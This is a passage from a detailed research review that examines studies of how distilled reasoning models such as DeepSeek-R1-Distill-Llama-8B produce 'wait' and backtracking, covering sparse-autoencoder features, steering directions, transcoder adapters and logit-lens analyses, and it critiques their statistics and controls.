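- **Feature 744 (suppressor): returning to the start.** At 1.5, the model proposed going back to the "initial approach", trying another prime and starting over.
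- **Feature 25929 (suppressor): concluding or retrying.** At 1.0, the model briefly tried another approach, decided that its solution was the only one and ended its reasoning. At −1.25, it wrote "Wait a second, hold on" and asked whether three primes without 2 might work.
- **Feature 31748 (promoter): recalling knowledge.** At 1.5, the model wrote "Wait" and said it had just remembered a question about "Goldlerian Numbers", which it seems to have made up. At 1.25, it drifted to news about the U.S. government.

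With the suppressor features 188 and 744 at a strength of 1.25, the continuations still began with "Wait", but what the model wrote next changed. Their effect on the reasoning therefore isn't just a result of "Wait" being absent. However, the steered model often named a behaviour without carrying it out. With feature 744 turned up, it said several times that it should start over but made little progress on a new attempt.

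When turned up, many of the features that promote "wait" quickly made the model produce only "WaitWaitWait" or "wait wait wait". When the researchers turned these features down, "wait" disappeared. Their best guess is that such features contribute directly to the word, and they say it is unclear whether the features can also trigger a particular kind of reasoning. Several other features made the model wrap up when steered one way and reason for longer when steered the other.

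### Why turning up the promoters did not bring "wait" sooner

Troitskii and colleagues also counted the characters before the first "wait" in each continuation. They expected turning up the promoters to shorten this distance and turning up the suppressors to lengthen it. The suppressors delayed the word considerably, but the promoters also delayed it slightly. The researchers attribute the promoters' delay to oversteering, meaning steering so strongly that the model's normal processing breaks down. Turning the features down had the opposite effects. In the conference version, but not in the preprint, they write that the results match their expectations.

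Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, describe how this could happen. In a simplified model, they proved that most tokens' probabilities rise as steering gets stronger, then peak and fall, while a few tokens' probabilities keep rising. They observed the same pattern in real language models. It occurs because steering raises several logits at different rates. Suppose, for example, that "Wait" starts at a probability of 0.20, "But" at 0.01 and everything else at 0.79, and that each unit of strength adds 2 to the logit of "Wait" and 3 to that of "But".

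| Strength | Probability of "Wait" | Probability of "But" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Steering moderately with this feature promotes "Wait", while steering more strongly replaces it with "But". Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, at extreme strengths, a real transformer's output depends only on the steering direction, not on the prompt. If that direction favours "Wait" most, the model should write the word repeatedly, as it did in the loops. Their analysis of the rise and fall covers difference-of-means directions, and they leave features from sparse autoencoders to future work. Oversteering is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for these features.

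The loops can't explain the delay, because a continuation that opens with "WaitWaitWait" has no characters before the first "wait". Other promoters must have delayed the word. If oversteering was the cause, the delay should be smaller at strengths of 0.5 and 0.75. The researchers generated continuations at those strengths, but their chart shows only strengths from 1 to 1.5 in each direction.

The test is even harder to interpret because steering began exactly where the unsteered model writes "Wait". The unsteered distance was already zero, so no promoter could reduce it and any disturbance could only delay the word. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much delay comes from disturbance alone, but the paper reports no such comparison. The difference between promoters and suppressors is better evidence, since the added vectors were scaled in the same way for both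 groups and the suppressors caused a much longer delay.

### Accuracy and length on 100 mathematics problems

To test whether the effects hold on other problems, Troitskii and colleagues steered the model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems on which it scored 86% without steering. They kept the responses containing "wait" and sampled 100 problems, 81 of which the model had solved. They steered with each of the four features at a strength of 1.5, but only for the first 100 tokens, because steering throughout made the text worse. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano rated how well each steered response matched the intended behaviour, from 1 to 100.

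| Feature turned up | Accuracy | Median change in length | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | | |
| 188, uncertainty | 84% | +429 tokens (28%) | 83 |
| 744, returning to the start | 81% | +473 tokens (39%) | 58 |
| 25929, concluding | 79% | +310 tokens (21%) | 31 |
| 31748, recalling knowledge | 61% | +526 tokens (45%) | 36 |

With 100 problems, differences of two or three points mean very little. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars makes them too narrow on small tests, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 81 correct answers out of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 72% to 87%, which includes the results for all three suppressors. The model also samples its words with some randomness, so a second run without steering could differ by a few points.

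The drop to 61% is too large to dismiss in this way. Its interval, about 51% to 70%, is entirely below the unsteered model's. Comparing the same problems with and without steering leads to the same conclusion. The net loss of 20 correct answers would be least convincing if as many answers as possible had changed in both directions, with all 19 wrong answers becoming right and 39 right ones becoming wrong. Even then, chance alone would produce such a lopsided split only about once in a hundred times. So turning up feature 31748 almost certainly reduced the model's accuracy, at least at this strength. The example with the invented numbers suggests that one reason is that the model uses its first tokens on irrelevant memories. But this was the only promoter tested, so the result doesn't show whether promoters in general reduce accuracy.

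The increase in length is less informative because it occurred with all four features. These include feature 25929, which had led the model to conclude its response to the primes problem and so should have made responses shorter. Perhaps its tendency to make the model conclude depends on the prompt, or on the lower strength of 1.0 used in that example. Any strong disturbance over 100 tokens might also make the model write more while it recovers. A random direction would again have been a useful comparison.

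The judge's scores are also hard to interpret. Troitskii and colleagues read some of the responses and concluded that the judge underestimates how well the steering works, so they treat the scores as lower bounds. But the judge's instructions named the intended behaviour and identified the steered response, which could raise the scores. Reasoning traces also often contain expressions of uncertainty without steering. One could find out how much of feature 188's score of 83 comes from the feature by asking the judge to rate unsteered responses, or responses steered with feature 744, for uncertainty.

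### From contributing to "wait" to triggering it

The study shows that the 100 features are active before "wait" in at least some of the traces. Troitskii and colleagues also conclude that their features "not only predict wait tokens but also shape how the model reasons". The scores can't support the claim about prediction, because they come only from places where "wait" followed.

Turning up some promoters is enough to make the model repeat "Wait" in a loop. Adding the directions for features 188 and 744 can change what the model writes about, and the judge's scores offer some support for this beyond a single prompt. The study doesn't show that a feature can start backtracking where the model would not have done it anyway. In the primes problem, the model was about to re-check its answer when the steering began, so the features redirected a check that was already likely. A stronger test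 would add a promoter at moderate strength in the middle of a smooth calculation and see whether the model goes back to an earlier step.

The evidence that the promoters are necessary is even weaker. "Wait" disappeared when the researchers steered some promoters negatively, but subtracting a direction can do more than remove the feature, as with Venhoff and colleagues' steering vectors. The researchers acknowledge that steering a feature negatively may not have a meaningful effect, since its activation is never below zero. They also don't report whether the model stopped checking its work or only stopped using the word. Setting the promoters to zero throughout a trace, then looking for corrections that don't begin with "wait", would address both problems.

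Troitskii and colleagues list three limitations of their study. They studied one model family, so the method may need changes to work on others. They looked at a narrow part of reasoning and may have missed other important markers and mechanisms. They also did not work out how features in different layers influence one another, so the study doesn't explain what activates a promoter or suppressor.

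## A direction in the base model that makes the reasoning model backtrack

Ward and colleagues studied the same two models as Troitskii and colleagues, but looked further back in the trace and used no dictionary of features. They computed one difference-of-means direction from the distilled model's activations and another from those of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same text for both, taking activations at tokens well before a backtracking sentence.

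### Taking the direction from earlier tokens

The distilled model wrote traces for 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtrack. In simplified notation, the direction is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i \in D_+} \bar a_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \bar a_i,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average activation over the chosen tokens of trace $i$, $D$ is the whole dataset and $D_+$ is the part with backtracking.

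The choice of tokens to average limits what the direction can represent. Venhoff and colleagues had used mostly tokens from the backtracking passage itself, and *ReflCtrl* (2025) takes its direction from steps where the model is already reflecting. A model's activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so activations from before a backtracking sentence cannot encode the "Wait" that opens it. If a direction computed from those earlier tokens still causes backtracking, it probably represents something that comes before the behaviour.

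Ward and colleagues tried many positions and steering strengths. At layer 10, the best window was about 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence. This window usually covers the start of the previous sentence. Directions from it steered better than those from the backtracking position itself. In the multiplication trace from the first section, the window before "Wait" would cover roughly "4 is 64," which happens to be the error.

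Ward and colleagues don't explain why the earlier window works better. One possible reason is that a direction taken from the backtracking sentence partly encodes having just written "Wait", after which the model would normally move on to the check. The result also doesn't show when the model decides to backtrack, because they chose the window for the effect of its direction when added back, not for how well it marks that moment.

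### One direction, two models

Ward and colleagues measured backtracking as the share of words in a trace that were "wait" or "hmm". Adding the base-derived direction to the distilled model raised this share about as much as adding the reasoning-derived one. Neither direction had this effect in the base model. The researchers also computed directions at all 32 layers, and both kinds steered the distilled model best around layer 10.

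The two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Unrelated directions in the models' 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude. But both models read the same tokens, and one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, so directions for quite different behaviours might match just as closely across the two models. The cosine similarity of the deduction directions would help test this, but the researchers don't report it.

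Counting words is a rough way to measure backtracking, and it becomes less reliable under steering. Without steering, GPT-4o agreed that 63% of the sentences flagged by the word count were backtracking. At the two highest steering strengths in the comparison, it agreed on only 48%. Some of the disagreement arose because GPT-4o labelled some backtracking sentences as uncertainty. When the researchers read flagged sentences, they judged about 83% to be real backtracking. The effect is therefore unlikely to consist only of extra "Wait"s, but the increase in the word count may overstate the increase in backtracking.

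### Controls and the effect of noise

Ward and colleagues compared the base-derived direction with five other changes to the distilled model's activations:

- adding the overall mean activation;
- adding random Gaussian noise;
- self-amplification, which lengthens each activation without turning it;
- adding a direction for deduction, built from sentences that derive a conclusion;
- adding a direction for initialising, built from sentences that restate the problem.

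The backtracking direction produced far more "Wait"s than any of these. The deduction and initialising directions are the most informative comparisons, because they show that not every direction built from a labelled part of a trace has this effect. The list lacks a direction for expressing uncertainty, which would have been the hardest test because Venhoff and colleagues found that their uncertainty and backtracking directions overlap moderately.

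Noise also raised the share of "Wait"s somewhat, and the text seemed to stay coherent, but the researchers didn't explain why. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests one possible cause. In that study, steering pushed Llama-3.3-70B off topic, and the model sometimes wrote phrases like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. When given the off-topic opening without steering, the same model corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, against 2 to 3% with steering. So the corrections were largely a response to the off-topic text itself. Noise might similarly cause the distilled model to make a mistake that it then corrects.

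The backtracking direction could also work partly by causing errors that the model then backtracks to fix. One could test this by checking whether the steps just before an induced "Wait" contain more errors than ordinary steps.

### The direction does not spell "wait"

A duller explanation would be that the direction simply raises the logits of the cue words. To test it, Ward and colleagues applied the logit lens and averaged the result over the relevant tokens:

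$$s(v) = \frac{(W_U v)\cdot m}{\|m\|_1}.$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $m$ has a 1 for every token containing "wait" or "but" and a 0 for all others. The base-derived direction from layer 10 had no significant positive score. Directions from later layers scored positively but steered less well. The layer-10 direction must therefore produce most of its effect through computation in later layers rather than by directly raising the logits of these tokens.

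The score averages over every token containing a string such as "but", including "button" and "distribution", so it could miss strong promotion of a few spellings of "Wait". However, the later directions scored positively, so the score can detect direct promotion when there is enough of it.

### What the transfer implies

Ward and colleagues conclude that reasoning training repurposed a representation the base model already had. In a blog post about the study, Ward, Lin and colleagues describe it as some concept "upstream of backtracking" that both models represent but only the reasoning model uses to backtrack. They don't know what the concept is. Their tests of "uncertainty" were inconclusive, but Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues later found that a direction fitted to a model's stated confidence steers backtracking (*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in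 Reasoning Models*, 2026).

The transfer from base to distilled model is not very surprising. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained to improve mathematical performance often work partly in related models. For example, vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the base model 28% of the gain it got from its own vectors. Fine-tuning evidently leaves much of the activation space unchanged. Ward and colleagues' more interesting finding is that the base-derived direction has no measured effect in the base model.

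Although the direction was computed from the base model's activations, the distilled model wrote the text, and its behaviour determined which tokens went into the average. The direction may therefore represent something as plain as "this solution is nearly finished", which is often true before the distilled model backtracks. In that case, the distilled model would still be using an existing representation in a new way, but the representation wouldn't be a concept about reasoning.

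The failure in the base model also has several possible explanations. The base model might lack any link between the direction and backtracking, or it might have a weak one that training strengthened. It might also reconsider in words that the count doesn't include. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *From Emergence to Control* that the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected on its work in only 0.6% of cases on a mathematics benchmark, partly in different words from a reasoning model's. One of its answers had a numbered step that began "Reconsider the relationship". When the researchers gave it a distilled model's reasoning, cut off just before a reflection, the rate rose to 18.6%.

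Zhu and colleagues also steered base models with a reflection direction. They computed it by comparing activations at the token just before "wait" with activations at identical tokens, such as other full stops, that were not followed by reflection within 100 tokens. This controls for the form of the token, which subtracting an overall average may not do. (*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also removes the part of the activations that encodes the content of the problem.) Strengthening the direction raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 44.8% to 56.8% and made its answers about twice as long.

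This suggests that Ward and colleagues' finding that the direction does nothing in the base model may apply only to one model, one measure and perhaps one kind of context. It doesn't directly contradict their finding, because the models and the steering formula differ, and answers can become longer and better without containing more reflection. Someone could test this by giving Llama-3.1-8B a trace cut just before a "Wait", adding the direction there, and having a person look for any form of reconsideration.

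Other evidence on repurposing is mixed. In an example from *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training received its own wrong reasoning followed by "Wait," and then wrote that its answer was wrong. So a model can have the ability to correct itself without tending to start on its own. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* also finds that a distilled Qwen model produces hesitation words largely through computation already in the base model. However, in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Venhoff and colleagues rebuilt reasoning models from base-model parts and recovered about 76% of the performance gap for models trained by reward but only 11% for distilled ones. Ward and colleagues' model is distilled, so repurposing may explain only a small part of what its training changed.

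### Steering without predicting

The direction and backtracking sometimes occurred without each other. Ward and colleagues projected the distilled model's layer-10 activations, after subtracting their mean, onto the base-derived direction. In a trace about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, the projection was positive on tokens throughout the text, not only before backtracking.

Some of this density is expected, because a plain direction isn't trained to be zero on most tokens, as a crosscoder feature is. After centring, even a random direction would have a positive projection on about half of all tokens. The weak relation to backtracking is the more important failure. By GPT-4o's labels, fewer than 2% of sentences backtrack, so a signal that is positive in much of the text would mostly give false alarms. The evidence comes from case studies, with no measurement of how badly the direction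 predicts backtracking.

A direction can steer a model well but predict its behavior badly. Steering depends on what later layers do with the added vector, while prediction also depends on how much the activations vary along the direction for unrelated reasons.

In a made-up residual stream with two entries, both entries are higher by 1 on average before backtracking, so the difference of means is $(1, 1)$. Variation unrelated to backtracking has a standard deviation of 5 in the first entry and 0.5 in the second. Used as a probe, the difference of means scores a random backtracking case above a random other case only 61% of the time, because the first entry is so noisy. A probe that relies almost entirely on the second entry does so 92% of the time. But if later layers use only the first entry to produce "Wait", adding that probe's direction will have almost no effect, while adding the difference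 of means will make "Wait" more likely.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on real models with a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives little weight to entries that vary for unrelated reasons, and a very large one gives back the difference of means. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best probes ranked 96 to 98% of pairs correctly, while the difference of means managed 60 to 89%. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the direction that detected best had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means at an equal side effect on neutral text. For sentiment, the best probe steered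 about as well as the difference of means.

Other studies also find that a direction can separate two cases well but steer poorly, and that a difference of means isn't always the better choice for steering. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues used a difference of means to perfectly separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones in a Gemma 2 model, but adding it made the model invent answers more often. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, the direction with the best linear separation scored 0.156 on a measure of successful steering, while an average of several probes scored 0.530.

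So Ward and colleagues' direction could cause backtracking even though it predicts backtracking poorly when used as a probe. Layer 10 may still contain enough information to predict backtracking. A probe trained on the same early window might predict it well from other directions, but the researchers don't report training one.

### Several weak signals instead of one

Ward and colleagues propose that their direction is one of several heuristics that the model combines to trigger backtracking. As a toy version, suppose there are three signals, each normally 0 or 1, and the logit of "Wait" relative to everything else is

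$$z = -6 + 2(h_1 + h_2 + h_3).$$

The probability of "Wait" is about 2% with one signal on, 12% with two, and 50% with all three. So $h_1$ would often be on with no "Wait" after it, and "Wait" would sometimes follow when $h_1$ is off. But an experimenter who raises $h_1$ to 3, beyond its normal range, gets a probability of 50% even with the other two signals off.

The researchers also note that their direction induces backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones, and they take this as a sign of a combination of signals. In the toy model, raising $h_1$ from 0 to 0.5 likewise leaves the probability below 1%. But a single signal with a high threshold would produce the same pattern, so the observation can't distinguish the two accounts.

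A proper test would first require identifying the other signals. The features that Troitskii and colleagues found are candidates, although they come from a later layer and a later token. The combined signals should predict backtracking on new traces better than any one of them alone. Small pushes along several directions at once should have the effect that now requires a large push along one. The same push should also have a larger effect at positions where the other signals are already high.

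Ablating the signals would test whether they are necessary for backtracking. If this proposal is right, ablating only Ward and colleagues' direction should reduce backtracking without ending it, and ablating the whole set of signals should nearly end it while leaving the rest of the reasoning intact. Ward and colleagues report no ablation of their direction, so it is unknown how much of the model's ordinary backtracking depends on it.

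## Tracing how the word "wait" is produced through the layers

Later layers must turn Ward and colleagues' layer-10 direction into the word "wait". Two 2026 studies examine such steps in another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and has 28 layers (numbered 0 to 27). One traces a "Wait" back to the features and tokens that contributed to it. The other decodes the residual stream at every layer just before the word appears.

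### Learning only what training changed

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward, Icard and Potts keep the base model's feed-forward blocks and train a small module beside each one to supply whatever reasoning training changed. They call this module a transcoder adapter. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its input it has to produce the gap between the two models' feed-forward outputs. Everything else, including attention, comes from the reasoning model. With $B$ for the base model, $R$ for the reasoning model and $T_\ell$ for the adapter at layer $\ell$, the combined "replacement model" computes

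$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attn}^R_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{ffn}^B_\ell(h'_\ell) + T_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Training changes only the adapters. The loss penalises differences between the replacement model and the real reasoning model in their residual streams and next-token probabilities. It also penalises feature activity to keep the features sparse. To compute another term, the bridging loss, the researchers pass one model's residual stream through the remaining layers of the other and compare the outputs. When they left this term out, the residual streams still matched closely, but mixing layers from the two models gave much worse predictions.

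Adapters represent only the difference between the models, so they don't require separating shared features from exclusive ones, as a crosscoder does. Using one adapter per layer also shows where in the model a change occurs. But a feature that training added may be a new computation on information the base model already had, rather than a new concept.

Adapters also don't capture changes to attention. To test the effect of this, Hu and colleagues removed the adapters, leaving a hybrid with the reasoning model's attention and the base model's feed-forward blocks. The hybrid's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's at 28.5% of positions, compared with 9.2 to 13.6% with the adapters. The hybrid also gave short answers and showed little sign of reasoning. With the adapters, responses were about as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50 to 90% of the accuracy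 gain from reasoning training. Changes to attention alone are therefore not enough to produce long reasoning, though they may still be necessary.

### What the new features respond to

For most of their analysis, the researchers used an adapter with 8,192 features per layer, or about 229,000 in all. On average 1.4 features per layer are active at a token, which comes to about 39 across the whole model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini classified 7,000 of the features from the texts that activated them most and the tokens they promoted. It judged about 48% to be general language features, such as those for punctuation, and 37% to concern technical content in mathematics, science or code. Only about 9% seemed related to reasoning behaviour, and these fell into three types:

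- **Output features** promote particular words. One at layer 18 mostly promotes spellings of "wait".
- **Simple input features** are active on particular words or phrases. One at layer 4 is active on "error-prone", even in a sentence about DNA replication.
- **Abstract input features** depend on the wider context. One at layer 8 is active where a result contradicts the problem statement.

Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may have added more domain knowledge than reasoning-specific mechanisms, though they call their feature count a rough measure. I think it is too rough to support much of a conclusion. The example texts were 71% mathematics, 21% code and 8% science, so many features were bound to look technical. The count also gives every feature equal weight, whatever its effect on the output. Descriptions based on a feature's strongest examples were 82 to 84% accurate at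 identifying strong activations but only 69 to 73% accurate for others, where guessing would give 50%.

### Following one "Wait" backwards

An attribution graph shows how much each part of a computation contributed to a chosen output. The nodes here are the input tokens, the active adapter features and the possible next tokens. The researchers work backwards from the next token's score, assigning credit with a variant of the gradient method that Troitskii and colleagues used for their attribution scores. Credit can pass through the base model's feed-forward blocks, but those blocks aren't nodes.

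The main example is a competition problem that asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which 17 divides 97. In base $b$, these numbers are $b+7$ and $9b+7$. Since $9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$, the first divides the second only if $b+7$ divides 56, which gives $b = 21$ and $b = 49$. After about 1,100 tokens, the replacement model had correctly written that the two bases add up to 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

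The largest contributions to "Wait" came from output features that promote hesitation words. Very few other adapter features fed into these, and those that did were mostly "template features", which are active only on formatting tokens in the prompt, such as the marker that opens the user's turn. The rest of the attribution went directly to the input tokens through the base model's computation. Earlier hesitation words in the trace also contributed directly to "Wait", which the researchers explain by the base model's tendency to continue patterns in the text.

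They found no meaningful contribution from the answer "70", and no adapter features for checking a result or expressing uncertainty. The census showed that the adapter has features that respond to contradictions, but they made no visible contribution here. Graphs for a "Wait" in the middle of a trace, and for one after a typo in the prompt, looked similar.

This makes the "Wait" look more like a habit than a response to doubt about the answer. However, the graph doesn't break the base model's computation into parts, so it can't rule out a check there. The answer was also correct, so a "Wait" that follows an actual mistake, like the one after "404" in the multiplication trace, would be a better place to look for error detection.

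Hu and colleagues also take the graph as support for Ward and colleagues' view that reasoning training repurposed existing representations. (Jake Ward co-wrote both studies.) The small number of links between adapter features fits that view. But the credit that flows "through the base model" also passes through attention layers that reasoning training changed, so some of the information reaching the output features may be new. This possibility is worth taking seriously because *ReflCtrl* found that, in a smaller distilled Qwen model, the attention heads most aligned with a direction for reflection were concentrated in the later layers.

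### Removing and adding the features

To test whether the two groups in the graph control hesitation, the researchers first identified all the features in each group. They counted a feature as a hesitation output feature if "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively" was among the ten tokens it promoted most, which gave 4,812 features. They counted a feature as a template feature if at least 80% of its strongest examples were at one fixed position in the chat format, which gave 811. Together the two groups make up about 2.5% of the adapter's features.

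The researchers then removed these features from the full adapter or added them to the hybrid, and let the models write complete responses.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full adapter | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Without either group | 0.5 |
| Hybrid | near 0 |
| Hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation output features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

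Removing both groups also shortened the average response from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. At these rates, the number of "Wait"s in a typical response falls from roughly 43 to about two. Even adding or removing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

Hu and colleagues describe the features as necessary and sufficient for hesitation words. They concede that the necessity is not very surprising, because they chose most of the features for promoting those words. Still, Troitskii and colleagues' study lacked this ablation. Hu and colleagues counted only the word "wait", so the ablation doesn't show whether the model also stops checking its work.

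The evidence for sufficiency is more informative. Neither group of features has much effect alone in the hybrid, but together they produce almost five times as many "Wait"s as the sum of their separate effects. But the hybrid already has the reasoning model's attention, so the result doesn't show that these features could make the original base model produce "Wait".

The template features can't determine where a "Wait" appears, because they are active at fixed positions near the start of the text and their activations stay the same while the model writes the rest. They might signal to later layers that this is a reasoning response, which would explain why the output features have so little effect without them. The timing would then have to come from whatever activates the output features at the end of some sentences and not others. The graphs trace the timing information only as far as the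 base model's computation.

### The cost of less hesitation

Without the two groups of features, the replacement model was as accurate as before on three of four benchmarks: MATH500, AMC23 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). On AMC23, its responses shrank from 7,200 to 3,200 tokens. On AIME25, the hardest of the mathematics sets, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. The model attempted each of that set's 30 problems ten times, so the drop amounts to about 18 of 300 attempts.

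The researchers repeated the test in the original reasoning model. It has no adapter to remove features from, but removing a feature is equivalent to adding a copy that writes the same vector with its sign reversed. They therefore added

$$-\tfrac12 \sum_{i \in H} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

to each feed-forward output, where $H$ is the set of features to suppress. Subtracting the full amount made the text incoherent, perhaps because the features had learned from the replacement model's activations, which differ slightly from the real model's. At half strength, responses became shorter and accuracy fell slightly. The finding therefore holds in the real model, but the intervention is cruder.

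*ReflCtrl* provides an independent test with a different method, subtracting the reflection direction only at the first token of each reasoning step. The table shows the effect of the strongest suppression reported, averaged over ten runs, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500.

| Model | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: accuracy | MATH-500: tokens | MATH-500: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −48.5% | −1.75 points | −31.6% | −3.84 points |
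| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −43.2% | −0.08 points | −32.2% | −2.22 points |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −0.14 points | −20.9% | −0.34 points |

Removing hesitation lowers accuracy more in some models than in others. QwQ-32B lost almost nothing. The Llama model that both Troitskii and colleagues and Ward and colleagues studied lost more, including 7.7 points on high-school computer science questions. On MATH-500, its accuracy hardly changed on problems it usually got wrong. It fell by 3.2 points on problems it usually solved and by 6.8 points on those in between, although there were only 41 of the latter. Checking seems to help most when the model can solve a problem but doesn't do so reliably.

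A likely reason accuracy falls so little is that many "Wait"s re-check work that is already right, as in the problem about bases. Models can also correct some errors without writing the word. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes such as "3 + 4 = 6" into reasoning traces for GSM8K problems. Distilled DeepSeek models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55 to 78% of cases, they carried it through to a wrong conclusion in the trace but then gave the right final answer. The effect persisted on new problems that could not have been in the training data, and when the researchers hid the question, leaving only the faulty trace. But silent correction probably explains little of the preserved accuracy on ordinary problems, because without inserted mistakes, a right answer followed a wrong trace in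 at most 1.9% of cases.

### From "but" to "Wait"

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, follow the computation forwards. They used the logit lens to decode every layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and of a 36-layer model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. From responses to 200 GSM8K problems, they collected 535 positions just before a "Wait" in the first model and 1,553 in the second. They divide the layers into three stages:

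| Stage | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Words that the logit lens shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent control | Layers 8–15 | Layers 11–22 | "detailed" or "concise" |
| Semantic pivot | Layers 16–21 | Layers 23–27 | "but", "however", "so", "therefore" |
| Overt behaviour | Layers 22–27 | Layers 28–35 | "Wait", "Hmm" |

They identified the control stage separately, by adding one of two instructions to each problem, asking for either a detailed or a concise reasoning process. The difference between the resulting activations gave a direction at each layer. By the end of the stage, the top tokens for this direction were words such as "detailed" and "extensive", and those for the opposite direction were words such as "concise" and "shorter". Some of these tokens could reflect the wording of the prompt, since the instructions themselves contained "detailed" and "concise".

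The other two stages come from the positions before "Wait". In the DeepSeek model, turning-point words such as "but" and summarising words such as "so" become prominent around layer 18. "Wait" enters the top 20 tokens only at layer 21 and then rises until the model is likely to write it. To measure the balance in the pivot stage, Du and colleagues define a "deep-thinking trend" at layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{DTT}_\ell = \frac{\overline{P_\ell(\mathcal T)}}{\overline{P_\ell(\mathcal S)}},$$

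where the numerator is the average decoded probability of the turning-point words and the denominator is that of the summarising words. A ratio above 1 means that the layer favours a turn over a conclusion.

They then intervened at the start of the supposed chain. Adding "Be detailed" to the prompt moved the activations along the control direction, raised the ratio in the pivot stage, and made reflection words more likely in the last stage. Adding "Be concise" had the opposite effects. Steering with the control direction had the same effects, which grew with the steering strength, and also changed response length. The pattern recurred across 371 positions that preceded "Hmm" and, in answers to medical questions, 731 positions that preceded "Wait".

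These experiments are good evidence that a change in the middle layers affects both later stages, but they don't establish that one stage causes the next. The same change could promote "but" in the pivot layers and "Wait" in the last layers independently. One way to test this would be to remove the components in the pivot layers that favour "but" and "however" and check whether "Wait" becomes less likely.

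The order of the words is also less clear than the names of the stages suggest. For the DeepSeek model, the turning-point set includes "Wait" and the reflection set includes "But". Du and colleagues track the overlapping words separately and find that the overlap accounts for much of the turning-point set's high probability in the last layers. The drop in the probability of "so" as the probability of "Wait" rises is clearer evidence of a change between stages. Du and colleagues class "Alternatively" as a non-reflection word, although Hu and colleagues count it as a hesitation word.

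The forward analysis, like Troitskii and colleagues' scores, covers only positions just before a cue. "But" and "so" often start sentences, so they might become prominent in the same layers at any sentence boundary. Decoding a matched set of boundaries where the model continued without a cue would show whether the pivot stage is specific to "Wait".

### How far the two accounts agree

The layers in the two studies match fairly well. Hu and colleagues show eight randomly chosen reasoning-related output features, all from layers 16 to 21, and the two that most clearly promote "wait" are at layers 18 and 21. If features at these layers raise the word's score, the logit lens should start to show it at about layer 21, where Du and colleagues first find it among the top 20. Eight features are a very small sample, but the full list of 4,812 would allow a proper comparison. Both studies also find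 that the prompt influences hesitation long before the word appears, through its formatting in one study and its instructions in the other.

The two accounts disagree about how much reasoning comes before the word "wait". Du and colleagues compare their three stages, beginning with "latent monitoring", to human metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). But their control direction represents the level of detail requested in the prompt, and their experiments don't show the model monitoring its work for mistakes. The attribution graphs suggest a shorter route, in which the prompt format and information from the base model drive the output features. Both accounts could still be right. A base model can already predict when "but" or "so" might begin a sentence, and if the pivot stage is mostly that ability, the adapters would not contain it.

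Phan and colleagues offer some evidence that "Wait" is connected to error detection after all. They computed a "critique vector" by averaging activations over correct final answers that followed a faulty trace, then subtracting the average for answers that followed a correct trace. In a 32-billion-parameter distilled model, applying the logit lens to this vector at layer 57 of 64 gives "Wait" as the top token, with "however" and "but" close behind. All three appear at the same late layer, which fits the overlap in Du and colleagues' last stage better than a strict sequence from one kind of word to the other.

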